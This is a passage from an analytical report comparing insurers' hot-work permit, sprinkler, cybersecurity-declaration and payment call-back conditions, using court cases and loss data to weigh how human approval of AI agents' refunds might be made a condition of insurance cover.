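3. The authoriser checks the site. The fire pump must be on automatic, the sprinkler valves open and the extinguishers ready. Within 35 feet (about 10 metres), workers remove or shield anything that could burn and isolate sources of flammable gas.
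4. The authoriser signs a permit for a particular job, place and worker. It lasts for one shift.
5. A named fire watch guards the area during the work and usually for an hour afterwards. FM then normally expects three more hours of monitoring.
6. The fire watch and the monitor sign off, and the authoriser makes a final check and files the record.

The length of the fire watch and later monitoring after hot work depends on the building. FM accepts a 30-minute watch with no later monitoring if the building is noncombustible and anything combustible is inside closed equipment. It recommends a one-hour watch and five hours of monitoring for a combustible building with unprotected hidden cavities. UCF gives 60 minutes as the minimum watch under NFPA 51B, a US National Fire Protection Association standard.

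A retailer could borrow several of these steps for its refund agent. Under If's rule against signing for one's own work, a sales clerk would not be able to tell the agent to issue a refund and then approve it. As a counterpart to the fire watch, someone could check large refunds again an hour later, when the bank might still be able to stop a payment.

If's permit has three copies, which would make it harder to invent a permit after a fire. The issuer keeps one, another stays at the workplace and the third goes to the security office or gatehouse. A retailer that holds the only copy of its approval log could edit it after a loss. An insurer could reduce that risk by having the software send a copy of each approval elsewhere as it is given.

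### When cover depends on the permit

An insurer may recommend a permit without making it a condition of cover. The insurer If, for example, includes a disclaimer on its permit form that the form does not alter the terms of any policy. A policyholder who ignores the form therefore loses cover only if the policy separately requires the precautions, and may still have breached another term even after filling it in.

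In Finland, the insurer If (2023) makes its hot-work instructions part of the policy terms for small and medium-sized companies. The instructions bind the policyholder whenever hot work endangers property that If insures.

Norwegian insurers share a set of safety regulations, the current version of which took effect in January 2024. Someone must fill in and sign a checklist before hot work starts, and a named fire watcher must stay for at least an hour after it ends. Both the watcher and the worker need a certificate from an approved course. A policyholder that hires a contractor must put these requirements in the written contract. If the policyholder breaks the rules, the insurer may refuse part or all of the payment, but Varan and colleagues point out that it must first show a causal connection between the breach and the damage. A missing signature should therefore not reduce the payment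 if the work was otherwise done carefully.

British policies are usually harsher. *Too Hot to Handle*, by Fenchurch Law, a firm that acts for policyholders, reports that hot-work terms are usually conditions precedent to liability. Disputes often concern what counts as "combustible" and whether anyone could have complied with the term.

### Three disputed claims

A roofing contractor lost its liability cover because nobody checked inside a garage after hot work on a roof. The policy required a "thorough examination" as soon as the work ended, including the other side of any roof or wall, and further examinations after 30 and 60 minutes. In September 2022, a fire started at a property where the contractor had been using heat to seal a roof. The customer was out, and the contractor had not arranged access to the garage, from which it could have inspected the underside of the roof.

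In *DRN-5366359* (2025), the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints according to what is fair and reasonable, rejected the contractor's complaint. Reports on the fire indicated that inspecting from the garage would probably have revealed smouldering. The contractor had watched the area for longer than the policy required, but the ombudsman did not accept the extra time as a substitute for looking in the right place. A manager who spends ten minutes studying an agent's summary of a refund would have the same problem if the policy required a check against the original order.

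The ombudsman also said that the insurer did not strictly need to show that the breach had increased the risk, although this one clearly had. The Insurance Act 2015 lets the policyholder try to show that the breach did not increase the risk, but the law firm Edwin Coe's *Builders beware* predicts that this will not help after a hot-work breach, because the breach will almost certainly have contributed to the fire.

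Covea, the insurer, lost a second dispute because it could not prove what had been in a room. In June 2019 a fire broke out while a floor fitter was using a hot air gun, and the building's sprinklers put it out. His firm's Covea policy required workers to move combustible materials at least 10 metres away, or cover any that could not be moved. It also required an extinguisher at the site.

Covea's expert thought a faulty gun might have ignited materials left nearby. The fitter had signed a statement supporting this, but later said he had reading difficulties and had not understood it. The fire service blamed the gun and some glue, although both sides agreed the fitter had used no combustible glue. The ombudsman found no conclusive evidence of combustible materials in the room. The policy required an extinguisher to be available, but did not require the fitter to stay and fight the fire. In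 the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4701259*, the ombudsman told Covea to reconsider the claim under the remaining terms and pay £200 in compensation.

Both policies had detailed conditions precedent, but only the roofer's insurer had good evidence of a breach. A signed checklist or a photograph of the cleared room might have settled the floor fitter's claim for either side. An approval gate that records what the manager saw could produce comparable evidence automatically.

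Taking reasonable care may not be enough to satisfy a condition. A 2012 High Court case concerned a serious fire at a gravel and sand plant on the Thames. The plant's owner blamed contractors doing hot work for setting fire to the rubber lining of a steel chute. The contractors' liability policy required them to cover combustible material that they could not move. The judge held that they had not been negligent. According to the law firm CMS, they had kept a fire watch for 75 minutes, and the court found that the sequence of events was not reasonably foreseeable.

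The judge nevertheless said that if the contractors had been liable, their insurers could have refused to pay, because the contractors had not covered the material as the policy required. According to XXIV Old Buildings' *TCC acquits insured of negligence and breach of contract*, he rejected the argument that they had complied sufficiently. The case predates the 2015 Act, and this part of the judgment did not affect the outcome. But a firm could act sensibly and still break a precisely worded condition. FM's form now has a separate line for equipment with combustible linings that workers cannot remove, and calls for at least an hour's watch and three hours of monitoring inside the equipment.

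### The duty to keep a sprinkler on

US insurers can add an endorsement that makes fire cover depend on protective equipment. A common version is the Insurance Services Office's *Protective Safeguards* (2016), from an organisation that drafts standard policy wording. The insurer lists the safeguards that apply to each building:

- an automatic sprinkler system
- an automatic fire alarm that covers the whole building and reports to a central or fire alarm station
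- a security service that makes hourly rounds when the premises are closed, with a device that records them
- a contract with a private fire department
- an automatic extinguishing and exhaust system for commercial cooking equipment
- any other system that the insurer describes

The policyholder must keep the listed safeguards that it controls in complete working order, keep automatic systems switched on at all times, and tell the insurer if it knows that a safeguard is impaired or out of use. If it fails to do any of these before a fire, the insurer will not pay for the fire damage.

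When a sprinkler or cooking system is shut off because of breakage, leakage, freezing or the opening of sprinkler heads, the policyholder need not tell the insurer if it can restore full protection within 48 hours. This exception excuses only the failure to give notice, and it does not mention planned maintenance.

The older exclusion in the Insurance Services Office's *Protective Safeguards* (2011) depended more on what the policyholder knew. The insurer could refuse a fire claim if the policyholder knew that a safeguard was impaired and did not report it, or failed to maintain a safeguard under its control. Suppose a plumber closes a sprinkler valve on Friday without telling the building's owner, and a fire starts on Sunday. The owner did not know the valve was closed, so under the older wording the insurer would have to argue that the owner failed to maintain the system. Under the newer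 wording, the insurer can also rely on the owner's duty to keep the system on, which applies even if the owner did not know it was off.

The newer exclusion also applies if the policyholder failed to comply "prior to the fire," with no limit on how long before. Read literally, it would bar a claim even if the policyholder had corrected the lapse months earlier, much like the old marine rule, although a court might well reject that reading.

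Hot work can itself cause a breach. The permit from the insurer If has a line for the person who disconnects and reconnects the fire alarm, presumably because smoke or dust from the work could set it off. A US policyholder that disconnected a listed alarm would breach the requirement to keep it on at all times, even with a perfect permit, so it would need to agree the interruption with its insurer first. An approval condition should have a similar procedure for software updates and other planned interruptions to the gate.

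A sprinkler condition is easier to monitor than a permit condition. The insurer can send an engineer to inspect the system before cover starts and ask for later test records. A factory that does 400 welding jobs a year could skip the permit for any of them, and an inspection in March shows little about a job in October. However, a closed sprinkler valve leaves the building exposed until someone opens it, while a missing permit affects only one job.

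A sprinkler also protects against mistakes by the person who signed the permit. FM's guidance on managing hot work notes that in past losses people made mistakes when clearing an area or controlling ignition sources, so working fire protection remains an important backup. For an AI agent, a similar backup might be a daily limit on total refunds that the payment system enforces even on refunds a manager has approved. An insurer could list that limit and the approval gate as safeguards, require the policyholder to keep them on and report known failures, and separately require approval for each large refund.

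### When the breach had nothing to do with the fire

The Protective Safeguards exclusion does not require any link between the breach and the fire. Some US states require one by statute, but the type of link varies by state.

Under section 3106 of New York's insurance law, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss" that the policy covers. If the policy covers distinct kinds of loss, the breach affects only the kinds whose risk it increased. A disconnected fire alarm would therefore not prevent a claim for a burst pipe. Similarly, unapproved refunds should not prevent the retailer from claiming for deleted records if its policy treats the two as distinct kinds of loss.

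The rule helps policyholders less when the breach and the loss are of the same kind. In a case summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, a fire policy stated that the alarm would be "fully operational," but the alarm was not activated when a fire broke out. The appeal court treated the statement as a warranty and upheld judgment for the insurer.

Under Texas Public Law's *Tex. Ins. Code Section 862.054*, a breach gives the insurer no defence unless it "contributed to cause the destruction of the property." Suppose a shop removes a required extinguisher from its kitchen, and lightning then starts a roof fire that destroys the stock. A New York insurer could argue that the missing extinguisher had materially increased the risk of fire damage in general, but a Texas insurer would have to pay for the stock if the extinguisher would have made no difference to this fire.

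In *Texas State Mut. Fire Ins. Co. v. Richbourg* (via Cetient), the court applied an earlier version of the Texas rule to a cotton gin. The policy would be void unless the owner installed three extinguishers and whitewashed or painted the inside walls. The court found no evidence that the breach had contributed to the fire, so the breach did not defeat the claim.

The Texas rule applies only to fire insurance on personal property, such as stock and equipment, so it would not govern most losses from an AI agent. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court had to decide whether the rule protected the owner of a vacant house. Cozen O'Connor's *Texas Supreme Court Clarifies Scope and Application of the “Anti-Technicality” Statute* reports that the fire had spread from a neighbouring property, and that both sides agreed the vacancy had not contributed to the loss. The insurer still won because the policy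 did not cover a house that had been vacant for too long, and the owner had not broken a promise by leaving it empty.

A similar rule for AI losses might therefore stop an insurer from denying a claim because the policyholder broke a promise to obtain approvals, but still let the insurer exclude unapproved refunds from cover. That approach may be less likely to work in New York, where the statute defines a warranty by what the provision does rather than by its label.

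### Evidence on fire losses

Sprinklers work well when a fire is large enough to set them off. The NFPA Journal (2022) reports that from 2015 to 2019, they operated in 92% of such fires in US buildings with sprinklers and were effective in 96% of the fires in which they operated. These figures imply a success rate of about 88%. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024) cites NFPA figures for 2017 to 2021 showing that 94% of fires in buildings with sprinklers stayed within the room or object where they began.

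Money losses are harder to interpret. From 2015 to 2019, buildings with sprinklers had 10% of structure fires and only 1% of the civilian deaths, but 9% of the direct property damage, so their average fire cost almost as much as one in other buildings. This is probably because owners tend to install sprinklers in large buildings with valuable contents. Among homes, which are more alike, the NFPA Journal (2024) found that the average loss per fire was 55% lower with sprinklers than without any automatic extinguishing system.

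These figures do not measure the effect of the insurance condition. Building codes require sprinklers in many buildings, and an owner might maintain them without an endorsement. The condition can help most in the 8% of larger fires in which the sprinklers did not operate, and only where the risk of losing cover would have led someone to repair the system or open a valve.

Hot-work losses in the United States appear to have fallen. *Structure Fires Started by Hot Work* (Ahrens, 2021) estimated 4,580 fires and $484 million in direct damage a year from 2014 to 2018. Safety+Health's *‘Structure Fires Caused by Hot Work’*, citing a later NFPA analysis, reports nearly 3,400 fires and $292 million a year from 2017 to 2021. The periods overlap by two years. The figures do not show how much hot work people did or how many jobs had permits, so the fall could have many causes.

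The Nordic countries offer better evidence, because their insurers introduced certification at known times. Norwegian insurers began to require it in 2001, and Varan and colleagues report that the number of hot-work fires has halved since then. In Sweden, Brandskyddsföreningen's *Reducing costs with Heta Arbeten® certification* reports a fall of around 75% in the total cost of claims since certification began in the 1990s. Both sources come from organisations that help run the schemes, and neither compares certified workers with similar uncertified workers.

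CFPA Europe's *Hot work starts fires costing millions* (December 2016) reported that hot-work fires remained far too common in Denmark despite numerous campaigns, while other Nordic countries with strict training and certification requirements had reduced the number of costly fires. Better tools or materials are therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, since Danish workers presumably had access to them too. The comparison is rough, though, because the countries may have differed in other ways, such as how they build roofs or record fires.

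Even if certification did reduce losses, the approval may have contributed little. The Norwegian insurers combined training with a signed checklist, extinguishers and a fire watch, and a trained worker may clear the area whether or not anyone signs a form. To measure the effect of approval, an insurer would have to compare jobs with the same training and precautions, some with a separate authoriser and some without.

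## Cyber cover, security declarations and their effect on losses

Cyber policies pay for losses such as ransom payments, interrupted business and the cost of restoring systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) puts the global market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Cyber insurers usually ask a firm to fill in a form about how it protects its computers, because they cannot check this as easily as a property insurer can send an engineer to look at a sprinkler valve. An insurer that wanted human approval of AI agent actions could start by adding a question to this form.

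### How an answer on a form affects cover

Insurers commonly ask whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone app. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the broker Marsh lists MFA first among its 12 key controls.

A "yes" on the form can affect cover in three ways, and a single policy can include all three. The hospital group Cottage Health had such a policy, and its insurer, Columbia Casualty, quoted the terms in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016). The table applies those terms to our retailer, supposing it had stated on its form that a manager approves every refund above $10,000.

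| How the policy uses the answer | When the insurer can rely on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The answer was wrong, and the retailer either meant to deceive or the error materially affected the insurer's decision | The whole policy is void |
| Condition precedent | The retailer did not keep up the approvals during the policy | No cover, perhaps for any claim, because the term refers to coverage under the policy as a whole |
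| Exclusion | The loss in any way involved a failure to keep up the approvals | No cover for that loss |

Cancelling a policy from the start because of a wrong answer is called rescission. The insurer normally returns the premium, and the policyholder loses cover for every claim, including those unrelated to the answer.

English law is more lenient toward honest mistakes by businesses. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged more had it known the truth can reduce its payment in proportion. Suppose the retailer paid a premium of $6,000, and the insurer would have charged $10,000 had it known that nobody checked the refunds. The insurer then pays 60% of what it would otherwise owe, so a $45,000 payment becomes $27,000. It can still cancel the policy from the start if the retailer answered deliberately or recklessly, or if it would have refused to insure the retailer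 on any terms.

### Three disputes over security declarations

For about two months in late 2013, the medical records of some 32,500 Cottage patients were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued and settled for $4.125 million. Columbia paid the settlement, more than $168,000 in defence costs and more than $860,000 for responding to the breach, but reserved the right to reclaim the money if the policy turned out not to apply.

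Columbia then tried to reclaim the full amount, about $5.15 million. Cottage had answered "yes" when asked whether it replaced factory default settings, installed security patches within 30 days and carried out yearly audits of the outside firms that held its data. Columbia alleged that a server still had its default setting, which allowed anonymous connections and had exposed the records to Google's search engine. It also alleged that some of Cottage's software was too old for patches to exist, and that Cottage had produced no evidence of the audits.

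Farella Braun + Martel's *New Case Highlights Deep Hole in Cyber Insurance Policies* calls terms like Columbia's "Mistake Exclusions." The law firm understandably objects to them, since companies buy cyber insurance partly to cover their own mistakes. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Devil Is in the Details of Cyber* notes that Columbia did not allege wilful or reckless conduct in its first lawsuit. The exclusion did not apply if an employee negligently got around a control, or did so deliberately without Cottage's permission, or if Cottage had replaced a control with one at least as effective. Columbia argued that these exceptions were irrelevant because the controls had never existed.

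An approval condition could include the same exceptions. The retailer would then keep its cover if a clerk secretly switched off the approval gate, but not if the retailer had never installed one.

The court dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. Mediation failed in February 2016. Columbia sued again in May, this time also asking the court to rescind the policy. Neither lawsuit appears to have led to a ruling on the merits, so Columbia's account of Cottage's security remains an allegation.

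The dispute between the insurer Travelers and International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, ended much sooner. ICS's president signed the application and a separate statement about MFA in March 2022. The policy began on 4 April, with a limit of $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and, according to Browne Jacobson, alleged that ICS had used MFA only for its firewall, not for its server or other systems.

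Travelers sued in July, and in August the two sides agreed to end the case. Under the agreement, the policy was void "from its inception" and ICS had no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own legal costs. The court entered the agreed order on 30 August without deciding whether ICS had misrepresented anything. ICS may have known its answer was wrong, or it may have thought MFA on the firewall justified a "yes."

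The City of Hamilton, Ontario, lost its claim under an exclusion for losses from breaches whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The city had not finished introducing MFA when attackers got in through an internet-facing server in February 2024. They disabled about 80% of the city's network and demanded roughly C$18.5 million. The city refused to pay and restored most of its systems from backups. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025).

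The local broadcaster CHCH gives the refused claim as C$5 million, although news headlines suggested that the refusal had cost Hamilton the full C$18.3 million. The city would therefore have paid most of the bill even if the insurer had accepted the claim. It hired lawyers to review the refusal, and they agreed with the insurer. The city took no further legal action for this reason, according to a staff report quoted in the Hamilton Independent, and no court ruled on the claim.

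Hamilton's exclusion was narrower than Columbia's because it applied only when missing MFA was the root cause of the loss. If a city employee had stolen data using their own valid login, missing MFA would probably not have been the root cause, and the insurer could not have relied on the exclusion. An approval condition could exclude only losses that a missing approval caused. This would be fairer to the retailer but would create more disputes about what caused a loss.

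The threat of losing cover did not get MFA installed in time. A staff member told councillors that the insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022, more than a year before the attack. One councillor said the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply, and asked how the council was supposed to find out if staff did not say so. An insurer that wants an approval condition to change behaviour may therefore need to make sure senior managers know about it, as well as the person who fills in the form.

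### Why a yearly form is weak evidence

A yes-or-no form cannot properly record that a firm has multi-factor authentication (MFA) on its firewall but not its server. Firms often have such partial protection because MFA is a nuisance to run. When the software company Kaseya asked 1,132 IT professionals and service providers which security practice caused the most friction in their work, 36% named MFA, twice as many as named any other. Attackers need only one gap, which an IT team might create by exempting an old system that cannot handle a second login step or a director who keeps losing their phone.

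People also give wrong answers honestly. *Firms Say They Limit Admin Rights* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 361 IT and security leaders for CyberFOX, which sells access-control software. Of these, 215 said their organisation closely followed the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access their jobs need. But 78 of the 215 (36%) also said that employees had permanent administrator rights on their devices, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. CyberFOX benefits from making this problem look common, though the respondents had little reason to lie, since no insurance depended on their answers.

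An answer that was correct when a firm gave it can later become wrong. For example, a firm might complete its form in January and in March buy a competitor whose staff log in with only a password. Underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price, may not learn much more at renewal. In interviews for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), one underwriter said that renewal for some clients involved checking only whether the business had changed or had made any claims in the past 12 months. The questions can also become outdated. Insurance Business' *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (2026) describes a shift in how ransomware gets into firms' systems that could leave clients with less cover than they think they have.

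The retailer could have all of these problems. Its finance director might answer from the company's written procedure without knowing that the gate covers refunds by card but not by bank transfer, or that in June the marketing team set up a second agent with no gate.

Insurers often check applicants' answers about security only after a claim. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models whether an insurer should audit after an incident, when applicants may have exaggerated their security to get a discount. As a simplified example, if an audit costs $20,000 and could save the insurer a $1 million claim, it is worth doing when the insurer has more than a 2% chance of finding a misrepresentation that lets it refuse the claim.

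If audits happen only after a loss, an honest firm learns about its mistake too late to fix it. Testing the retailer's gate before cover begins would avoid this. A simple test could have the agent request a $10,001 refund to a dummy account by each available route.

### What insurers can see from outside

Many cyber insurers also scan applicants' systems over the internet. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) dates the rapid uptake of scan data to the rise in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020. A scanner finds the websites, mail servers and other machines that a firm exposes to the internet, and can check which connections they accept and whether they run software with known flaws. Scans do not rely on the firm's own answers, and the insurer can repeat them throughout the year. For example, the insurer Coalition described monitoring and alerts during the policy period in slides for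 the NAIC (2024).

Security scans have some value in predicting claims. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, used a machine-learning model to compare firms' security when they applied for insurance with their later claims. The scan data came from the security company Bitsight and covered 62,000 organisations in 67 countries. Araullo reports in *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims* that the data could help insurers lower their loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by up to 16.4%.

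An insurer can lower its loss ratio by turning away risky firms, without making those firms any safer. A feature that predicts claims also may not cause them. Firms using one email security service were more likely to file claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*, possibly because they had set it up badly. An insurer that told its customers to drop the service might not reduce their claims.

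A scan also covers only the outside of a network. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes a choice between high-quality data about part of the network and low-quality data about all of it. A scan usually cannot show whether a firm's backups work or whether its administrators need a second proof of identity to reach an internal server. It might have found the server through which attackers entered Hamilton's network, but without a valid password it may not have shown whether that server required a second proof.

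An approval gate is even harder to verify from outside. Scanning the retailer's website would not show whether a manager had approved yesterday's refunds, so the insurer would need records from the gate or a live connection to the agent's activity.

### Do the required controls reduce losses?

MFA protects individual accounts well. The 2024 review cites a Microsoft study in which MFA reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, and a Google study in which MFA tied to a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones.

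The results for whole organisations are much weaker. The same review describes a 2023 study by Marsh that compared 11 controls with insurance claims. Firms with MFA claimed less often, but the reduction was the smallest of the 11. Firms that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to claim. The review suggests that MFA may be less effective when organisations introduce it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers. Marsh also tested the controls one at a time, which can mislead when firms adopt several together.

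In 2025 Marsh matched clients' answers about 12 controls to their claims and again found that how firms implemented the controls mattered. For example, software for detecting attacks on laptops and servers appeared to work best when firms installed it on a high percentage of their devices, Insurance Portal reports. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) found almost no correlation between MFA and breaches. MFA may still help, since firms may adopt it because they have just had a breach, which would hide some of its benefit.

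It is hard to separate the effect of a control from the effect of being a careful firm. In the 2024 review, 69% of organisations hit by ransomware that had MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does nothing to restore locked files, so the firms with MFA probably had better backups or were better prepared in other ways. Marsh's 2025 study may have the same problem. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals might stop a small break-in from becoming a serious one, but firms that rehearse probably also install patches sooner.

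Following the same organisations over time can reduce this problem. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) recorded when organisations changed their controls and compared incidents before and after. Incidents fell, though by only 4% to 9% in four financial organisations, perhaps because they already had strong security. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, but it does not rule out other changes at the same time, such as attackers moving to different targets.

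Insurers' own claims figures have a similar weakness. Chubb (2026) reports that US cyber claims became significantly less frequent between 2020 and 2022 among businesses of all sizes, and credits improvements in its clients' security. Many insurers were demanding more controls in those years, so their requirements may have helped. But higher deductibles would also have reduced the number of claims. In Chubb's data, claims among smaller firms also generally became more frequent over the six years to 2025.

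Like the sprinkler figures, these studies mostly measure the effect of having a control, not the effect of an insurer's requiring one. An insurer could measure the effect of a requirement by introducing it as policies renew. If it began requiring approval gates in January, retailers that renewed in January would have to install one about six months before those that renewed in July. The two groups should otherwise be fairly similar, so comparing their losses from AI agents during those six months would give better evidence than comparing retailers that chose to install a gate with those that did not.

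### Insurers as private regulators

Evidence from cyber insurance partly supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's view that insurers can do some of the work of government regulators. In Kaseya's survey, compliance or insurance requirements prompted security spending as often as attacks did, although that category combines insurers' demands with legal ones. After the attack, Hamilton strengthened its security, submitted a detailed application and was then able to renew its cover.

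Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, are much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that insurers often lack the incentive or the ability to make their customers safer. For example, an insurer that pays to find out which controls work cannot easily stop rivals from copying its requirements. If it helps a customer install better security, the customer may switch to a cheaper insurer the next year and take the benefit with it.

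Experience with cyber insurance supports some of these doubts. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) concludes that insurers have improved policyholders' basic security but do not yet influence it as strongly as they could. Most insurers still have a limited view of their clients' internal systems. Policyholders often don't use insurers' prevention services, sometimes because they worry that sharing information will raise their premiums or reduce their cover. Few small firms buy cyber insurance. These criticisms are somewhat more credible because the report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies.

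The 2024 review concludes that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because its evidence suggests that how firms implement a control matters more than whether they have it. This is a problem for insurers as well as governments, though the conclusion may be too pessimistic about insurance conditions, which can specify details such as which systems need MFA. But more detail also gives the policyholder more ways to break the condition without noticing.

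Insurers can partly solve the copying problem by sharing the cost of research. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice claims and turned it into advice that helped sharply reduce deaths. They want insurers to build a similar shared database of AI incidents. If it included records from approval gates, insurers could compare the refunds that managers stopped with the fraudulent ones they let through, and drop approval requirements that rarely caught anything.

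## Payment-fraud cover and the call-back check before money is sent

Cyber insurers often ask once a year how a firm protects its systems. Insurers that cover payment fraud may also require an employee to verify a payment instruction before money is sent, usually by phoning the supposed sender. This comes close to an approval condition for AI agents, because it specifies what a person must do before a particular action is taken.

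### What the check involves

In a typical payment fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier and emails a firm to say that the supplier has changed banks. The firm pays the next invoice into the new account and learns of the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money. Insurers usually call this social engineering fraud, and the limits on cover for it are often low. Ward and Smith's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* gives a common range of $25,000 to $250,000.

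A phone call to the supplier will usually expose the fraud, as long as the employee uses a number the firm already had, because a number in the forged email would probably reach the criminal. Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* (2023) reports that most policy forms now require independent verification of a change in payment instructions. Some also require the check to use a different means of communication from the request, so replying by email to an emailed request would not count.

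Under Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020), the insurer pays only if an employee checked the instruction using "a pre-arranged callback or other established verification procedure" before sending the money.

| Question | Intact's condition | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments? | Transfers of money, securities or other property, with no minimum amount in the endorsement | A $50 transfer needs the same check as a $500,000 one |
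| Whose identity? | The criminal posed as a vendor, a client or an employee with authority to order transfers | An impostor posing as a tax office may fall outside the cover |
| Who checks, and when? | An employee, before acting on the instruction | A call made by an AI voice agent would probably not count |
| Which channel? | A pre-arranged callback or another established procedure | The firm may have established a weak procedure, such as replying to the email |
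| What record? | The firm must document the check and supply the evidence with its claim | A firm that phoned but wrote nothing down may get nothing |

### Two employees and one forged document

Star Title, a Florida title company, lost $180,902.31 even though one employee had set up the payment and another had approved it. In August 2019 it was handling the sale of a house and had to pay off the seller's mortgage. An employee phoned the lender on a number the seller had provided, and a representative told her to request the figures by email. She then received an email that gave bank details for the payment and was forged in the name of a real employee of the lender. A matching fax arrived the same day.

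She checked the names, loan number, address and amount, which were all correct. On the day of the sale, a colleague compared the transfer with the paper file and approved it. The bank details matched because the file contained the same forged instructions. Neither employee phoned the lender to confirm the bank details.

Star Title's policy with Illinois Union covered up to $250,000 of such losses above a $25,000 deductible, so a valid claim would have been worth about $155,900. The policy covered a loss only if the criminal had posed as "an employee, customer, client or vendor" and Star Title had verified the request "in accordance with Your internal procedures."

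In *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor v. Illinois Union Insurance* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for the insurer. It found that the lender was not a vendor, because it had no contract with Star Title and sold it nothing. Star Title had also stated on its application that it verbally authenticated wire instructions, but it had not done so here. The court did not count the second employee's approval, because she had only compared the transfer with instructions that nobody had verified.

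In *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the lower court's result because of the lender's identity. It expressly declined to decide whether Star Title had failed to verify the request, so the lower court's view of the two-person check carries less weight.

Another objection to that view is that the two employees may have followed Star Title's actual procedures, since an executive admitted that the company had no policy of calling lenders to confirm wire details. The district court found the evidence about those procedures unclear and relied on what Star Title had told the insurer. An approval condition could avoid this argument if it specified the required check.

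A retailer's manager could easily repeat the second employee's mistake. If a forged email leads the agent to propose a refund, the proposal will match the email, so comparing the two won't reveal the fraud. It would be much better to compare the proposal with the original order and the customer's stored payment details. In Star Title's case, a call to the lender would probably have been enough, because when the first employee contacted the lender after the money went missing, a representative told her that the bank details were wrong.

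The policy also covered only the deception of an employee who relied on a false message. If a forged email had caused an AI agent to send a payment without involving anyone, the insurer could have argued that no employee had been deceived. A firm that hands its payments to an agent could therefore lose this kind of cover even if it met every condition.

### A condition that nobody could meet

The Children's Place, a clothing retailer, lost $967,714.29 in two payments in July 2017. According to its complaint, a hacker got into the email system of a supplier in Thailand and intercepted the form on which suppliers provide their payment details. The hacker had the real supplier fill it in, then changed the bank account and contact details before sending it to the retailer. A forged letter on the supplier's letterhead gave an audit as the reason for the change of account.

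An employee who phoned the number on the altered form might well have reached the hacker. The Great American policy guarded against this by requiring the retailer, as a condition precedent, to call the supposed sender "at a predetermined telephone number" and verify the instruction before paying.

The retailer argued that the cover would be worthless if a check counted only when it showed an instruction to be authentic, because no fraudulent instruction could pass and the insurer would never have to pay. In *The Childrens Place, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company*, Judge Salas agreed that such a reading would be absurd, and she read the condition as requiring an *attempt* to verify the instruction. But the retailer had not alleged that it made any attempt, so she dismissed this part of the claim with permission to amend it.

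If a policy requires only an attempt to verify a payment by phone, it is unclear how much effort is enough. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a chief executive who phoned a supplier to confirm a change of bank account and left a voicemail. Nobody called back before the forged invoices were due, so he paid them. The court ruled on a different part of the policy, but his voicemail might have satisfied a condition that required only an attempt. An approval condition can avoid this doubt by treating no reply as a refusal, however urgent the payment seems.

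Great American's condition also applied to only one part of the policy. The retailer had made a second claim under the computer-fraud cover, which did not require a phone call, and the judge allowed that claim to proceed without deciding whether it would succeed. An insurer that attaches an approval condition to one kind of cover should check whether the policyholder could claim for the same loss under another.

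These courts largely enforced the wording, although the Salas court read it less strictly so that the policy would still cover something. Policyholders continue to lose such cases. Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Mississippi rejected a law firm's claim under a social engineering endorsement. A causal-connection rule would rarely help a policyholder that skipped the call, because the call might have exposed the fraud.

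Lowenstein Sandler complains that insurers still charge for this cover while making it much harder to use. The criticism has some merit, because a firm that makes the call will usually discover the fraud and lose nothing, and a firm that doesn't make it has no cover. The insurer therefore pays mainly when the call itself goes wrong, for instance because a criminal has diverted the supplier's phone line. An approval condition would probably leave the policyholder with more cover than a call-back condition does, because a manager can review a refund carefully and still miss a fraud.

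### The Arup video call

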